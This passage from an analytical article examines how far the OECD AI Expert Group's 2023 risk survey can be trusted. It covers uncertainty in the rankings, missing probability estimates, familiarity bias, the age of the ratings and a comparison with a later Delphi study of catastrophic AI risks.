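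In June 2024 one member suggested surveying a wider set of experts, especially in universities and civil society, because governments already consult companies regularly. The OECD ran a larger survey that year on thresholds for advanced AI systems, such as an amount of computing power above which stricter rules apply. It had 166 participants from the OECD's network of AI experts, and another 45 people contributed to a public consultation. According to preliminary results the OECD presented in November 2024, participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes need different types of threshold. They also named the lack of reliable methods for estimating risks as an obstacle. Together, the survey and consultation reached at least three times as many people as the Expert Group had when it began, but they covered one narrow subject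 and most participants came from the OECD's own network.

### How much a rank means

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 members rated the risks, and that the risk in tenth place had a mean 0.1 higher than the one in eleventh. Subtracting each member's rating of the eleventh risk from their rating of the tenth gives 40 differences, some positive and some negative, with a mean of 0.1. If their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, is 2 points, then the standard error of the mean difference is

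2 ÷ √40 ≈ 0.32

The standard error estimates how much the gap would typically vary if the OECD asked other groups of 40 similar people the same questions. It is three times the size of the gap. A rough 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the gap, runs from −0.53 to 0.73, so another group could easily have ranked the two risks in the opposite order. With the same spread of opinion, the OECD would need about 1,600 raters to distinguish a gap of 0.1 from chance.

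The problem affects many more than two items. If the means of 38 risks were evenly spaced between 5.5 and 8.5, neighbours would be 0.08 apart, and the eleventh risk would lie within two standard errors of every risk from the fourth to the eighteenth. The first and last risks would be more than nine standard errors apart. Ratings like these therefore separate the top of a list from the bottom much better than they order the middle, and the cutoff for a list of ten out of 38 falls where many risks have similar means.

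The standard error matters for generalising to other groups, but the OECD arguably wanted to know what this one thought. If every member answered, the means describe the group exactly, and a gap of 0.1 is a small but real difference of opinion within it. The group could reasonably use that gap to set its own agenda, just as a committee can act on a 28 to 26 vote. But a government can't determine from it whether the eleventh risk deserves less attention.

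Much larger surveys also produce near ties. When Saeri and colleagues asked specialists for their three greatest concerns, 22.1% chose disinformation and influence and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, a difference of about one person in 200.

### Likelihood and speed

Members gave one number for probability and magnitude together, so the published lists cannot show which risks they thought most likely or most severe. In September 2023 members pointed out that the survey dealt mainly with the impact of AI and much less with how fast AI would develop. Speed matters because schools and employers would have more time to adjust if AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs over thirty years than if it did so in three. Members added that the impact depends on how well people and institutions learn and adapt, which a rater also has to guess. According to the OECD's summary, the Secretariat replied that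 it would later hold forecasting exercises with more focus on time horizons.

That became the experiment with Hypermind. In June 2024 the OECD told members to expect an invitation in July, and said it hoped the estimates would help it understand the diversity of their views. Its summaries of the group's next two meetings, in November 2024 and March 2025, mention no results. This is a pity, because forecasts can be checked against outcomes, while an importance rating of 8 can't be shown to be wrong. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a well-defined event by 2030, others can see whether it happens and, over many such questions, work out how good the forecaster is.

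Still, a government does not always need a probability to decide what to work on. The published lists are answers to a direct survey question about what governments should focus on, and it is a mistake to read them as forecasts.

### Familiar ideas

Some members warned that people favour what they already know. They thought this explained why risks received higher ratings than benefits, and why certain answers about AI safety, which is relatively easy to grasp, did well in the early results.

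Even with separate lists of ten, familiarity could still affect the ranking within each list, where a well-known danger such as a cyberattack is ranked against dangers that few people have thought about. But specialists know a lot about cyberattacks partly because so many have happened, so familiarity and evidence are hard to separate. One expert had almost the opposite worry, that the group underrated present and near-term developments compared with long-term ones.

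Members suggested that the OECD supplement the survey with a few visions of the future, to help people think beyond familiar concepts. The scenario exercises partly did this, but the Secretariat built the scenarios from the highest-rated items, so they could do little to correct any bias in the ratings.

### Agreement in general, disagreement in detail

From the start, members wanted their differences recorded. Even those who welcomed the consensus in the early results suggested keeping it general, because specifics tend to be more divisive.

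Two members can give the same high rating to better risk management and have quite different policies in mind. In the September 2023 discussion, members broadly agreed on controlling dangerous models but disagreed about how. One thought that comparisons with nuclear treaties quickly break down because the harm from AI is invisible, and others replied that radiation is invisible too. Another thought data protection law, which is not specific to AI, might be the best way to deal with some harms, while a colleague wanted to build up governments' capacity to regulate AI itself. One wanted debates on the broad effects of AI on society to take priority over narrower ones on safety.

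Members disagreed most about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The group's original tasks included identifying and reducing the risks of AGI, "taking into account differing views on likelihood and timing". A year later, members were not much closer to agreement. At the June 2024 meeting, several asked what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, and some proposed a separate strand of work on AGI, including the risk that humans lose control of such systems. Others thought the subject already received too much attention, both from people predicting catastrophe and from people predicting utopia. Some questioned whether AGI was a coherent concept, and one participant said that large technology companies often drive the discussion to attract funding.

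Daniel Faggella, a member of the Expert Group who runs the research company Emerj, attended the November 2024 meeting. According to Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI groups merge*, some participants were concerned about losing control of advanced AI, but most hesitated to make it a near-term focus. They may not have been a majority of the Expert Group, because the meeting was also open to delegates from the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that had just joined forces with the OECD. "Misaligned objectives" are still among the ten priority risks. This is compatible with the majority's hesitation because the phrase covers faulty goals in both today's systems and a hypothetical AGI, and a member who cares about only one of them can still support it.

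The paper's abstract presents the priorities without any measure of disagreement. In the body of the paper, PPC Land reports, the OECD acknowledges that some experts consider fears of AI disinformation overblown. It also gives widely differing economic forecasts, from a 1–7% rise in global GDP by 2033 to a possible tenfold increase over a longer period. These remarks show that a debate exists, but not how many members took each side or whether the dissenters had rated the item low. On the day of publication, participants in the group's meeting were still asking for a clear process to ensure that publications could reflect disagreement.

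### The age of the ratings

Members began rating the items in August 2023, fifteen months before the OECD published its lists. Some had suggested a later survey to see whether opinions had changed, and the Secretariat said it would consider whether that was feasible and useful. The OECD's summaries of the meetings in June 2024, November 2024 and March 2025 record no second round of ratings. At the March 2025 meeting, Stuart Russell announced a new survey, but the OECD planned to use it to design workshops on how AI capabilities might develop.

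Members rated the risks in 2023, when AI systems did only slightly better than chance on a test of PhD-level science questions. By 2025 AI systems outperformed human experts, as Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper. A member who gave a risk 5 for importance in 2023 because it seemed remote might well have given it 8 two years later.

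Some items on the lists become outdated more slowly. The case for clear liability rules, for example, does not depend much on the latest model. Members could also comment on the draft in the summer of 2024, but this did not involve rating the 131 items again, so a member who had changed their mind about several of them may not have said so.

Hobbs and colleagues took a different approach to an uncertain future. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends to build four scenarios for AI in 2030, using evidence available up to October 2025:

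- Progress stalls: AI quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but needs substantial help and is not reliable.
- Progress slows: AI handles clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- Progress continues: AI does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, often with high autonomy.
- Progress accelerates: AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive work and can pursue broad strategic goals.

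The OECD had first proposed 2035 as the target year. Members objected in March 2025 that AI could advance extremely fast and that policymakers would benefit from information about 2030.

The authors considered all four scenarios plausible but assigned them no probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the rate of progress. The scenarios add the dimension that members missed in the 2023 survey, but they do not rank risks or policies. A government could use them to test the older lists by asking whether each priority would still be urgent if progress stalled and sufficient if it accelerated.

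### A larger survey with separate probabilities

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, is the closest comparison to the OECD's survey of risks. The researchers recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, a public form and professional networks. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. These criteria let outsiders see what counted as expertise. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, mentions participants from the Korean and British AI safety institutes, universities, governments and financial companies.

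Participants gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November, after reading each other's anonymous reasons. Unlike a single round, this helps remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a definition. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

They estimated the harm from each risk by 2030 twice, once without additional measures and once assuming that governments and organisations make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity without additional measures:

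| Risk | No additional measures | 95% interval | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Without additional measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five were still above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. All 24 remained at 5% or more.

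Competition, concentrated power and cyberattacks are also among the OECD's ten priority risks. This overlap counts in favour of the OECD's list, because the two panels worked two years apart and seem to have had few people in common. Only one person on the attendance list of the Expert Group's first meeting, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, is also named as an author or participant in the Delphi study. The panels are not fully independent, since their members probably read much of the same research. The lists also differ in places. Environmental harm, for example, is not among the OECD's ten.

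Saeri and colleagues also report disagreement in more detail. Participants gave very different probabilities of catastrophe, so the researchers published the whole distribution for each risk. Only 26.8% of participants chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common top concern. In other parts of the study, the researchers separated disputes about facts, such as which groups are exposed to a risk, from disputes about values, such as who should be responsible for it. Better evidence could settle only the disputes about facts.

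The percentages need as much caution as the OECD's ranks. The participants were specialists in AI risk and had no proven record as forecasters. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and 20% of those invited through channels the researchers could track completed the survey. Europe and North America supplied 79% of the participants, so the study only partly avoids the OECD's geographical problem.

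The definition of "catastrophic" is also broad, covering financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. A participant who gave a risk a 15% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mostly of financial losses. The estimates that assume pragmatic measures are vague as well, because each participant had to imagine what those measures would be.

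The study also covers only risks, so it provides no comparison for the benefits and policy actions, which make up two thirds of the OECD's priorities.
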